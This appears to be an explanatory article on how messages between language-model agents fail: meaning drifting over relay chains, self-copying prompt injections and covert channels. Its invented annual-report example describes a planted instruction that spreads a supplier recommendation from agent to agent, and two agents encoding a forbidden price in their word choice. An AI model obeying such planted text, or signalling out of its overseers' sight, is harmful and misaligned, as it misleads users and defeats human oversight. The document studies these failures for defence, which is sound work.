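# Semantic drift, prompt infection and covert channels between language-model agents

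## How agents exchange messages and three ways it fails

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text) running in a loop with tools, standing instructions and usually some memory. Companies increasingly run these agents in groups that divide up a job and send one another text. Researchers have documented three ways this exchange goes wrong. Semantic drift is a change in a message's meaning as agents pass it on. Prompt infection is a malicious instruction that agents obey and copy into the messages they send, so that it spreads from agent to agent. A covert channel is a way to pass information that the agents' overseers do not know about or cannot read.

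Groups of agents can be large. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering it. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), traffic between agents could plausibly outgrow all traffic that involves people before anyone understands how to make these interactions go well. Agents already work together efficiently when each treats the other as a tool with fixed inputs and outputs, but they have trouble dealing with one another as long-lived peers.

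### The agent, its context and its memory

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model receives a text and produces more text, sometimes including a request to use a tool, such as one that searches the web, edits a file or sends an email. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

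A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has no other information about the job. The context opens with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions about the agent's job and the product it is part of. After that come the user's requests, the agent's own earlier output, tool results, any files and notes it has loaded, and messages from other agents. These sources sometimes conflict. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that staff who read transcripts of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, found single requests that combined an instruction to add documentation as appropriate with an instruction from another source not to write comments. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but this took some extra thought.

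A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and its recall of any one detail gets worse as the context fills. The software around a long-running agent therefore clears the context from time to time, and the agent needs some record of its work to continue. Often the model summarizes its history and starts again from the summary. Or the agent keeps a memory file, which it writes as it works and rereads later. An agent playing Pokémon used this method to keep tallies over thousands of steps and resume its plans after each reset. Claude Code users once had to ask for something to be saved to memory, but the agent now saves what it judges relevant on its own.

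A summary can leave out, in Anthropic's words, "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later", so an agent can lose a caveat even when it summarizes text only for its own later use. A memory file has the opposite weakness, because it keeps a planted sentence that the agent can read again in later sessions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, explains that such a sentence is hard to trace because the planting looks like an ordinary write, the harm begins weeks later with an ordinary read, and no single session contains evidence of both.

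### Routes between agents

Agents reach one another by four main routes. The simplest is a direct message. Anthropic's product documentation page *Message your other Claude Code sessions* explains how one running copy of the coding agent can list a user's other copies on the same machine and write to them. Agents in the AI Village experiment have a group chat and email. Kozobarich followed that experiment as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

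Agents communicate more slowly through shared files. One agent edits a document or a program, and the next agent to open it sees the change. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents work on a shared codebase, and they produced 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions. Shared memory is similar, but it exists only to pass information to other agents. Martin's 1,000 agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work.

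Side effects of tools are the easiest route to overlook. When one agent uses a tool and another sees the result, information passes between them even though neither wrote a message. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) mentions a food-delivery tool that lets several people's agents fill one group cart. An agent that opens the cart learns something about what the other agents' users want.

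Most real deployments mix the routes. The agents in *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies, had individual email accounts, a private chat server and persistent storage. Agents also use these routes in ways the operator did not intend. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents adopted attack techniques that other agents had posted on a message board.

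### Chains, hubs and full connection

A group's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a function C(i, j, t), which equals 1 if agent i can send a message to agent j at time t and 0 otherwise. A hop is one transfer of content from one agent to the next.

In a chain, each agent writes only to the next one. Huang and colleagues built a chain in which an engineer, an advertising designer and a product manager turn a technical report into an advertisement, and only the engineer sees the report. In a hub, a central agent hands out work to the others. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a hub in which one agent plans the research and creates further agents that search in parallel. In a fully connected group, every agent can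 write to every other agent. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three competing sellers each post a price and broadcast a short message to their rivals.

The shapes differ in how many hops content needs to get from one agent to another. A chain of n agents has n − 1 links, and content takes n − 1 hops to travel from end to end. A hub with two-way links also has n − 1 links, but no agent is more than two hops from any other. Full connection puts every agent within one hop but takes n(n − 1)/2 links. For 1,000 agents, that is 499,500 links, compared with 999 for a chain or hub. A message therefore has the most chances to change in a chain, while one bad message can reach every agent at once in a fully connected group. In a hub, the risk lies with the central agent because everything passes through it.

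The paths agents can use to communicate can differ from the topology they were assigned. Martin's team was instructed to work as a hub, with one lead and 999 helpers, but every helper could also read and write the common database, so any two of them could communicate through it.

Agents usually send each other ordinary language, and usually much less of it than the sender had. A subordinate agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens (pieces of words) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) grant that plain language lets people follow and correct the agents, but argue that it inherently loses information. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which the model turns into a sentence to send a message. Many different states produce the same sentence, so the receiver cannot recover the original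 state from it. They argue that the resulting error accumulates from one exchange to the next.

It is hard to dispute that the mapping loses something, but less clear that the losses must build up. A receiver needs only the part of h that matters for its job, and an agent can repair a mistake if it has access to the original source, which it does not have in a strict chain.

### Instructions and data in one stream

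Much of the trouble between agents arises because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) expresses this as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the user's data, and ‖ means that the two texts are joined end to end. If d contains a sentence phrased as an order, nothing in this operation stops the model from following it. A prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly obeys as an instruction.

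Developers use tags to divide the stream into roles, such as system prompt, user, tool result and the model's own reasoning, which carry different authority. Tool results "should inform but not command", as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put it in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Their experiments suggest that the tags only weakly affect how models identify these roles, and that the style of the text can outweigh them. They trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity, using identical text under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only what the tag contributes. Then they put text in the style of a model's own reasoning under the user's tag. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the classifiers gave an average probability of 85% that the text was the model's reasoning and only 2% that it came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data,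 the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Conventional computers have a similar problem. They keep programs and data in one memory, and attackers learned to supply data that the machine would run as code. Engineers responded by making each region of memory either writable or executable, never both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) draws this comparison and describes most current attempts to separate instructions from data in a model's context as "best-effort heuristics". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful but not a hard boundary.

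*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that process instructions and data in one shared representation without an enforced separation between them. The proof does not establish how rare successful injections can become in such models, and it does not apply to designs that enforce the separation.

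An agent reading a web page can use the information on it and ignore any instructions. It can't treat messages from other agents that way, because following their instructions is often its job. Martin's helpers, for example, had instructions to expect work from the lead. Chu ranks the usual sources of instructions in the order developer, operator, user, environment, and bases trust in peer agents on their role. A message from another agent may be legitimate either as information or as a command, and the receiver has to tell which it is from text that looks much the same in both cases.

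### One company report, processed three times

An invented example illustrates each failure. Four agents work in a chain on a company's annual report. The reader extracts the main points, the summariser shortens them, the planner decides what a briefing for investors should cover, and the writer drafts it. Only the reader sees the report, so its content reaches the writer after three hops.

Suppose the report states that profit rose 12%, mostly because of a one-off insurance payment. The reader notes both facts. The summariser, short of space, writes that profit rose 12%, helped by exceptional items. The planner makes "12% profit growth" the lead. With no other information, the writer tells investors that the company is growing at 12% a year. Each step would pass as competent editing, but the caveat is gone and one year's jump has become a trend. This is semantic drift, and dropped caveats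 are a common form of it. In the advertising chain that Huang and colleagues built, omissions made up 32 of the 61 changes of meaning they coded.

The planner could have asked which exceptional items were meant. Agents in a pipeline may be less likely to ask than the same model working alone. When Huang and colleagues gave ambiguous requests directly to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it asked what the user meant. They then placed it at the front of travel and trading pipelines and ran four scenarios three times each. It never asked for clarification, and in one scenario it picked one of the places named Springfield without checking which was meant. Twelve runs on an old model are thin evidence about current systems, but they show that a model that asks for clarification when working alone can stop asking when it is part of a pipeline.

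Suppose someone has hidden a sentence addressed to AI systems in the report's appendix. It tells them to recommend a certain supplier and to repeat the sentence in whatever they write. The recommendation is the payload, the part that tells an infected agent what to do besides copying. The reader agent should treat the sentence as part of the document's content, not as an instruction. If it obeys instead, it copies the sentence into its notes. Text from an untrusted document then carries more authority, because the summariser has been told to work from those notes. The same thing happens at the next two hops, and the briefing recommends the supplier. If the planner also saves the sentence to its memory file, next week's briefing on a different company will start out infected.

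Without the instruction to repeat the message, this would be an ordinary prompt injection, and it might well have stopped at the agent that read it. To spread, a malicious sentence has to survive the same shortening that removed the caveat about the insurance payment.

To illustrate the covert channel, suppose the report is clean but has a confidential annex that gives the lowest price at which the owners would sell the company. The reader's system prompt forbids it to pass the price on. Its notes to the summariser are accurate and don't mention the price, but the reader chose their wording from many equally natural options according to the figure. The summariser interprets that choice in the same way and recovers the price. Somebody may have given the two agents this shared interpretation, or they may have settled on it in earlier exchanges. A filter that searches for the figure finds nothing,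 and a person who reads the notes sees nothing wrong with them.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Is an attacker necessary? | Would a person reading one message notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic drift | The meaning changes as agents shorten and rephrase | No | Rarely; the change shows only beside the source |
| Prompt infection | Agents obey an instruction that reached them as data, and copy it onward | Yes, to write the instruction; the agents then spread it | Often, if the instruction is in plain words; less surely if it resembles a normal task |
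| Covert channel | Agents pass on information out of their overseers' sight | No, though a person may set one up | No, if the signal lies in the choice of wording |

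## Loss and change of meaning when agents relay a message

Semantic drift is a gap between what an original message meant and what the last agent in a relay takes its version to mean. Huang and colleagues write this as D(φ(m₀), φ̂(m_K; h)) > 0, where m₀ is the original message, m_K is the message after K hops, and D measures the difference between two meanings. The function φ gives a message's meaning for the task, and φ̂ gives the meaning the last agent takes from it, given that agent's own history h.

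D has to suit the task. In the invented example of the annual report, the briefing has drifted if it omits the one-off insurance payment, because investors would then value the company differently, but not if it omits the auditor's address. A summary leaves things out on purpose. It drifts when an omission changes what the reader would conclude, or when it states something the source did not. Whether an omission counts as drift therefore depends on the reader, and an agent that shortens a text often does not know who will use it three hops later.

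Two other problems resemble drift. An agent can lose track of its goal during a long job, for instance when a summary of its own history drops an instruction. This changes the agent's task rather than the content of a message, and it can happen to an agent working alone. Model collapse occurs when developers train several generations of models on text that earlier models wrote, and the rarer kinds of text gradually disappear from the output. Retraining changes the model itself, whereas a relay changes only the text, so an operator who kept the original message can go back to it.

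### Three measures and what they miss

Researchers study how messages change in relay by using transmission chains. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text and passes on its own version, and the researchers record every version. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett used this design with people in 1932.

The easiest way to measure drift is embedding similarity. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. This score mostly reflects the topic. "Profit rose 12%" and "profit rose 12%, mostly because of a one-off payment" get a high score, although an investor would act on them differently. In an experiment in *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), texts that had lost two thirds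 of their marked facts still had a similarity of about 0.78 to the original.

Counting marked facts avoids this problem. The researcher lists the facts in the source beforehand and checks which remain at each hop. This shows which facts disappear and when, but it ignores additions and can miss changes in how the facts relate. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a small open model translated an English news item into Thai and back 100 times. The original reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the final version, a small car receives $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock, and there is an explosion. A simple count of preserved facts could still include the car, the accident and the number 50,000.

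For their own measurements, Mohamed and colleagues instead checked the later text against the original. They used a method called FActScore to split the later text into single claims, and had a judge model check each one. This catches the invented explosion but misses omissions, so a text that keeps one true claim and drops twenty can score perfectly.

A model judge can also compare the two texts as a whole. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 grade drift from 1 (full factual agreement) to 10 (fabrication), with 4 to 6 for texts that omit important constraints. A judge can notice a missing caveat or a reversed relation that the other measures overlook. But the single grade combines omission, exaggeration and invention, and it depends on how the judge interprets the texts. Model judges also do not always agree with people. In a different task, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) compared six recent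 models with human reviewers on whether the instructions in published experiments steered the agents too much. Agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Attractors

When agents relay messages along a chain, the messages could change in no particular direction, or different texts could move toward the same result. An attractor is a state that repeated exchanges move toward from many starting points. Attractors also appear when agents converse freely, with no message to preserve. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure attractors.

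They took 20 human-written texts and sent each through chains of 50 agents, with five runs for every combination of six models and three tasks. The agents had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At every hop, software scored the text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, the researchers then fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start:

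x_final = I + s · x_initial

I is the line's intercept and s is its slope. Suppose the output of one chain becomes the input of another, and the same line still applies. After k chains in a row, the value is

x_k = sᵏ · (x_initial − l) + l, where l = I / (1 − s).

If s lies between −1 and 1, sᵏ shrinks toward zero as k grows, and the value approaches l wherever it started. Perez and colleagues call l the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. Differences between the starting texts remain in full at a strength of 0 and disappear after a single chain at a strength of 1.

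In a hypothetical example, the property is reading difficulty, measured in years of schooling, and the fitted line is x_final = 9 + 0.25 · x_initial. The position is 9 / (1 − 0.25) = 12, and the strength is 0.75. A legal text that starts at 20 is at 14 after the first chain, 12.5 after the second and about 12.1 after the third. A children's story that starts at 8 goes to 11, then 11.75, then about 11.9. The strength of 0.75 means that each chain removes three quarters of the remaining distance to 12.

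The strength describes a whole chain of 50 hops. If the pull were equally strong at every hop, 0.75 would mean that each hop closed about 2.7% of the gap, but the method does not guarantee that it is. The straight line also allows only one resting point. With two of the Llama 3 models, positivity scores gathered around two separate values. In such cases, the computed position can fall between the two values, where few texts end up.

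Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Attractors were stronger in looser tasks, and were strongest when agents continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties, and its scores quickly converged near zero. Attractors were weaker in Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B.

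Testing models over a single hop can mislead someone choosing one for a long chain. When agents took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one hop but much more toxic after nine.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007) had earlier given a mathematical account of why chains converge, with learners that follow Bayes' rule. Each learner sees data d from its predecessor and starts with a prior p(h), its degree of belief in each hypothesis h before seeing any data. It combines the two into updated beliefs p(h|d), picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to them, and produces data for the next learner. Suppose that one learner's hypotheses follow the prior. Its data then follow p(d), and the next learner's hypotheses follow

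Σ_d p(h|d) · p(d) = p(h),

which is the prior again. The prior is therefore a resting state, and under mild conditions a chain reaches it from any start. After enough steps, the output reflects what the learners believed beforehand and nothing of the first message. The result depends on random picking; learners that always choose the most probable hypothesis need not settle on the prior.

The Bayesian account gives a cause for convergence and predicts a whole distribution of outcomes. The regression used by Perez and colleagues estimates where a measured property settles and how much of the starting value remains, but doesn't explain why. They chose it partly to avoid assuming that language models have priors in the way people do. Their results also make that assumption harder to apply, because the strength and sometimes the position of an attractor changed with the task. The instruction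 may help to set the prior, but using this to explain the results would require measuring the prior separately rather than inferring it from where the chain ended up.

### One news story over 100 hops

Ghafouri and Ferrara ran the most detailed of these experiments. Each agent was a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash that had no memory of earlier steps and was told to share "the important parts" with the next agent. The source was an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three public libraries. The researchers marked 26 facts in it and ran 100 separate chains of 100 hops each.

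On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts survived, or 34%. The text shrank to about 50 words. Survival depended heavily on the kind of fact:

| Kind of fact | Share left after 100 hops | Hops until half were gone |
|---|---|---|
| Place names | 100% | More than 100 |
| Organisation names, sums of money, quantities | About half or more | More than 100 |
| Dates, vote counts, people's names | 25–50% | 7 to 57 |
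| Percentages, claims, hedges, quotations, durations | Less than 25% | 1 to 3 |

The chains kept the outline of the story but lost most of what a reader would use to judge it. Hedges had a half-life of one hop, while the statements they qualified often lasted longer, so a councilman's warning that costs were likely to rise could become a statement that they would.

Nearly all the loss happened in the first 20 of the 100 hops. By then, about two thirds of the 26 facts had gone, and the count had nearly settled at around nine. If each hop had removed the same proportion of the remaining facts, the share kept per hop would have been (8.8/26)^(1/100), or about 98.9%, and 26 × 0.989²⁰ ≈ 21 facts would have remained after 20 hops.

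A likely reason is that some facts are lost more easily than others. The fragile ones disappear early, leaving a 50-word text made up mostly of durable facts, with little that the next agent would drop as unimportant. Real pipelines usually have only a few hops, so they operate where the loss is steepest. A result measured over 100 hops is therefore relevant even to a chain of four agents.

At the end of each chain, the researchers told one more agent to present the information to a human reader. The average number of facts hardly changed, from 8.7 to 8.8. The final agent had only the shortened text and could not restore what earlier agents had left out.

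#### Certainty, viewpoints and emotion

Ghafouri and Ferrara studied certainty by writing ten short texts about the link between artificial sweeteners and weight. The most cautious text called the link speculative, and the most extreme called it a mathematical fact. The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0 to 10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 hops, the cautious texts had become more assertive and the overconfident ones less so, with scores gathering around 4.4 and the variance between texts falling by 98.5%.

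These figures fit the attractor formulas. The gap between the average scores of the five more cautious texts and the five more assertive ones fell from 3.06 points to 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 3.06 gives a slope of about 0.08, so the attractor has a strength of roughly 0.92 over 100 hops and a position near 4.4. This is a serious loss when agents relay evidence, because a well-supported finding and a guess end up sounding about equally certain.

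Disagreement also faded as agents relayed a text. A text on data privacy began with three viewpoints, each attributed to people who hold it. On average, 0.91 of the three remained at the end, and only 59% of the final texts still included the point that the choice involved trade-offs. The agents increasingly presented the dispute as a framework of principles or factors, often in numbered lists that the source did not have, but they seldom took a side. In other chains, about housing and campus speakers, arguments that people tend to find persuasive kept 25% of their key terms, while weaker ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against a policy survived about equally well. Strong arguments had little or no advantage when each argument was relayed separately, so their advantage came mostly from competition for space in the same message.

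Emotional posts became milder, and the most intense ones softened the most. Anger, anxiety and joy usually remained recognisable after 100 hops, but only 4% of posts that expressed disgust still did so. When the final agent was then instructed to rewrite the text for a human reader, the share of anxious posts that still came across as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and most of the rest turned hopeful.

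#### What readers noticed

For each kind of content, about 200 people read either the original or the version from the end of the chain. Readers of the original library story answered an average of 3.24 of 4 factual questions correctly, and readers of the relayed version answered 1.69. Nearly everyone in the second group missed the number of new jobs and the name of the councilman who had voted against the plan. Most knew the level of public support, even though percentages in general had disappeared quickly. The average for a class of facts therefore does not show which individual fact will last.

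People noticed some of the damage, rating the relayed news story less informative and the relayed emotional posts less genuine. Their ratings of how fairly the text on a controversial speaker treated both sides fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7.

Readers did not notice the change in the texts about sweeteners. They found the relayed versions more credible than the originals, with ratings rising from 3.78 to 4.42 for the cautious text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the assertive one, and thought their level of confidence more appropriate. Part of this preference may come from the originals, which the researchers had deliberately made too timid or too boastful, so almost any move toward the middle would improve them. The finding shows that readers can prefer a version that has lost the author's original degree of certainty, but not that relaying makes normally written text more believable.

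### Translation chains and an advertising pipeline

Chains of translations also lose meaning, even though translators, unlike the agents in that experiment, are not allowed to leave things out. Mohamed and colleagues told small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to translate texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back while preserving all of the meaning. They repeated the round trip 100 times.

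The damage depended strongly on the intermediate language. For news articles, factual accuracy fell four to six times as fast through Thai as through French. The researchers suggest this is because the models were trained on much less Thai. Accuracy also declined when the models rephrased English news articles in English, so translation is not the only cause.

They also tested more complicated chains. After ten rounds, the share of claims that the original supported had fallen to 6.3% with two intermediate languages and 5.4% with four. They conclude that complexity adds to distortion. But each round takes three translations with two intermediate languages and five with four, so the comparison is between 30 translations and 50. The extra translations alone might explain such a small difference.

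*The Broken Telephone Changes Tone*, a 2026 study, examines changes in wording rather than facts in 600 BBC News articles over 12 rounds of translation, using 17 combinations of languages, models and chain designs. Hedges declined, while words that point to evidence or present a claim as fact became more common. The texts also became more formal, with fewer active verbs and more abstract nouns. The decline in hedges matches what happened in the library story. However, relaying does not always increase certainty, since the overconfident texts about sweeteners became more moderate.

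Huang and colleagues' pipeline, which turns a technical report into an advertisement, is closer to how companies use agents because each agent has a different job. The researchers ran it three times for each of five products. The products' average drift scores ranged from 5.67 to 7.33 on the ten-point scale, which corresponds to missing constraints or severe inaccuracies. Apart from omissions, the researchers counted 24 exaggerations, 3 misrepresentations and 2 fabrications.

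However, advertisements usually omit facts and exaggerate, whoever writes them. The experiment did not test a single agent writing the advertisement directly from the report, so it cannot show how much of the drift came from the handoffs rather than the task. It does show that such a pipeline produces text that would mislead a customer, even when every agent does its assigned job.

### How much the instruction matters

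One objection to all of these results is that the researchers' instructions produced them. An agent told to pass on the important parts will drop the rest, so the experiment may be measuring how well the agent follows instructions.

*The PIMMUR Principles* tests a version of this objection. It audits 576 simulations in which language models stand in for human groups, and argues that many of their findings come from the wording of the instructions. One experiment it repeats is a telephone game whose designers had told 15 agents to pass the message on as accurately as possible. The auditors reran the game with that request, without it, and with a request to be as inaccurate as possible. Similarity to the original message fell significantly faster without the request for accuracy.

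The request for accuracy therefore reduced drift, which is the opposite of what the objection claimed, and messages still drifted when agents had no instruction about accuracy. The audit also reports no statistically significant difference between chains without the request and chains told to be inaccurate, but this is weak evidence that the two drift equally. The estimated difference was four times as large as the one between chains with and without the request, and it missed significance only because the estimate was much less precise. The reproduction measured drift by embedding similarity alone, so it cannot show which facts the request protected.

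The audit criticises Perez and colleagues for a different reason. Their agents paraphrase a text without storing it in lasting memory, which is not how people spread rumours. This matters if the aim is to learn about human society, but less for software pipelines, where an agent often receives a text, processes it once and keeps nothing.

Together with the other experiments, this suggests that the instruction largely determines how fast meaning is lost. Perez and colleagues found stronger attractors in looser tasks, and Mohamed and colleagues found that stricter translation prompts preserved more facts. Loss occurred under every kind of instruction they tried, including explicit requests to preserve everything. The figure of 8.8 facts out of 26 comes from one model, one story and one instruction, and would change with a different prompt. The early loss of hedges has broader support, because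 it also appears in translation, where nobody told the agents to select what to keep.

### Remedies

Tighter instructions are the easiest remedy and the one with the most direct evidence. In Mohamed and colleagues' test on 30 news articles, the prompt that forbade adding, omitting or changing details preserved the most. They also varied temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds of translation through French and then held steady, while at the highest setting it kept falling. Low temperature makes a chain more stable, but it does not recover what was lost in the first hops. Strict instructions are also of limited use when an agent's job is to shorten a text, because shortening a report to one page requires omitting details.

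Giving every agent access to the source would address the cause more directly, because any agent could then check a doubtful sentence against the original. Huang and colleagues propose making all earlier work visible to later agents, but warn that each agent would have to process much more text. To reduce this, agents could pass along a reference to the relevant page and open it only when needed. The agent then has to recognise that something is missing, which is hard when the shortened text reads well. For example, an agent that reads "12% profit growth" has no reason to suspect that an insurance payment was left out.

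Ordinary software can also copy selected fields from one message to the next, so that no model rewrites them. The library experiment suggests using these fields for percentages, quotations, durations and hedges, which seldom survive, rather than place names, which survive anyway. A number and its qualification should share a field, because an agent that receives "12%" and "mostly a one-off insurance payment" separately can still use the first and ignore the second. However, someone has to decide in advance which details will matter. Exact copying also preserves any malicious instruction in a copied field, which a model's rewriting might have accidentally damaged.

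Another option is to make one agent responsible for checking the result. The best evidence for this comes from a related problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on tasks where safety conflicted with cost. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis patients that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did.

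Ordinary review by dedicated agents, the other programmers or the manager did not reliably close the gap. Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not work either. The dependable remedy was for the manager to write a document with the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and for one agent to make sure the finished program met them, with authority to change any part of it. Appointing that agent without the document helped with most models, but less consistently.

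Srinivasan and colleagues did not measure whether messages kept their meaning, so applying their result to relay drift is an analogy. The annual-report example gives a specific reason to think the analogy holds. A reviewer at each hop would compare the planner's outline with the summary and the writer's draft with the outline, and would approve both. The error becomes visible only when someone compares the last text with the first. A checker for drift would therefore need the original report, a list of the facts and caveats that the briefing must keep, and permission to correct the briefing. Huang and colleagues recommend that a person do this check before publication. The checker, whether a person or an agent, reads the source once however long the chain is, which takes far less reading than having every agent read it.

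## Conversations that converge and words that gain private meanings

A checker can catch drift in a relay by comparing the last text with the first. Agents that debate a question or work together for weeks have no original text to compare against, but their conversation can still drift. It may move toward a characteristic style or topic, regardless of how it began. A word may also take on a meaning that only the agents share, so a person could read every message and still misunderstand the conversation.

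### Where conversations end up

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with one agent instructed to support a statement and the other to oppose it. In the main comparison, seven models debated either a copy of themselves (self-play) or a different model. They turned every reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, which leaves mostly the manner of the reply rather than its subject.

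The self-play debates began in much the same place, but each model's debates then moved toward a different region. When the researchers repeated some of the debates, the new runs ended in regions comparable to those of the originals. The models also separated when neither agent had a side to defend, so the assigned roles do not explain the pattern.

Ko and Geiping also give a separation score, but the plots and repeated runs are better evidence that the regions differ. The score is the average squared distance between two models' final replies divided by the spread of one model's own replies, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separate regions. That average always equals the two models' spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score exceeds 1 for any data. Two models with identical spreads and centres would score 2, and four of the published scores are lower.

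To measure how models influence each other, let s_A and s_B be the final replies of models A and B in self-play, and m_A the final reply of A after debating B. The pull on A is

α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

Pull measures how far a model moved along the straight line from its usual ending to its partner's, where 0 means no movement along that line and 1 means the whole distance. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average pull, 0.665, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest, 0.266. Claude Haiku moved every partner more than the partner moved it. The difference was large with Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, but very small with Qwen 3.5. On average, the two endings in a mixed pair were 23.6% closer together than the same models' self-play endings. The gap shrank by 68% when GPT-4o mini was paired with GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash finished slightly further apart than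 in self-play.

Some of this pull may be due to chance. If a self-play debate ends unusually far from the partner's region, a typical ending in the mixed debate will look like movement toward the partner. The models also moved sideways by about 0.8 of the distance between the two self-play endings, so the pull accounts for only part of the change.

The text of the replies is separate evidence of influence. A judge model scored the replies for traits such as flattery, agreement and comments about the conversation itself. In self-play, where a model talks to a copy of itself, Claude Haiku averaged 0.331 for comments about the conversation, compared with 0.116 for Qwen 3.5. Claude Haiku's partners made more of these comments with it than they did in self-play. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite made their partners more flattering.

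Opinions did not follow this pattern. The agents answered a questionnaire about the topic after every turn. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutral from either side, some GPT opponents came to agree with the statement, and Grok stayed strongly supportive. Agents can therefore adopt each other's style without coming to agree, and a monitor that tracks only their positions would miss this change in style.

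The best-known conversational attractor is an older one, which Anthropic reported in 2025. Copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, repeatedly drifted into what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. Ko and Geiping recount that more than 90% of the conversations went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, using very little vocabulary by the end. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies, and that the effect built up over many turns. His explanation is plausible, but the cause is still poorly understood.

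Later work suggests that the spiritual theme is one case among many. Bricknell (2026) found several distinct end states in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and could predict them from the starting conversation. Lu and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in models' internal activity along which models drift from their usual assistant character during long conversations, especially when they reflect on themselves or talk with vulnerable users. In Ko and Geiping's debates, Claude Haiku characteristically commented on the conversation itself. Those debates do not directly test the 2025 finding, because the agents had a topic to argue about.

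### How success and failure settle a convention

A convention is a shared way of using a word or signal that agents settle on through interaction. Researchers study its simplest form with the naming game, in which two players each choose a name and score if they match. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) ran the game with groups of 24 agents that all used the same model. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if not. Each agent saw the choices and scores from its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a group.

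At first the choices are close to random and most games fail. To see what happens next, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and recorded how Llama 3.1 responded to each possible history. An agent kept its letter 99.4% of the time if its first game succeeded and switched 97.3% of the time if it failed.

This rule cannot produce agreement by itself. When an agent that chose Q meets one that chose M, both switch, so the group has as many Qs and Ms as before. The agents' longer memory breaks the tie. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. This gives M a small lead, so agents meet it more often. M then succeeds more often, and agents remember more of those successes, until everyone uses it.

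With ten letters, groups agreed by about the fifteenth round in every model except the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Ashery and colleagues call M's lead a collective bias. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game and 48.7% in their second, neither detectably different from an even split, but 56.3% in their third. Testing a single agent with no history would have found no preference. In the City St George's press release *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, Baronchelli calls this a blind spot in most current safety work, which concentrates on single models. Some biases, however, are visible in individual agents before they interact. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they individually preferred A, and groups settled on it.

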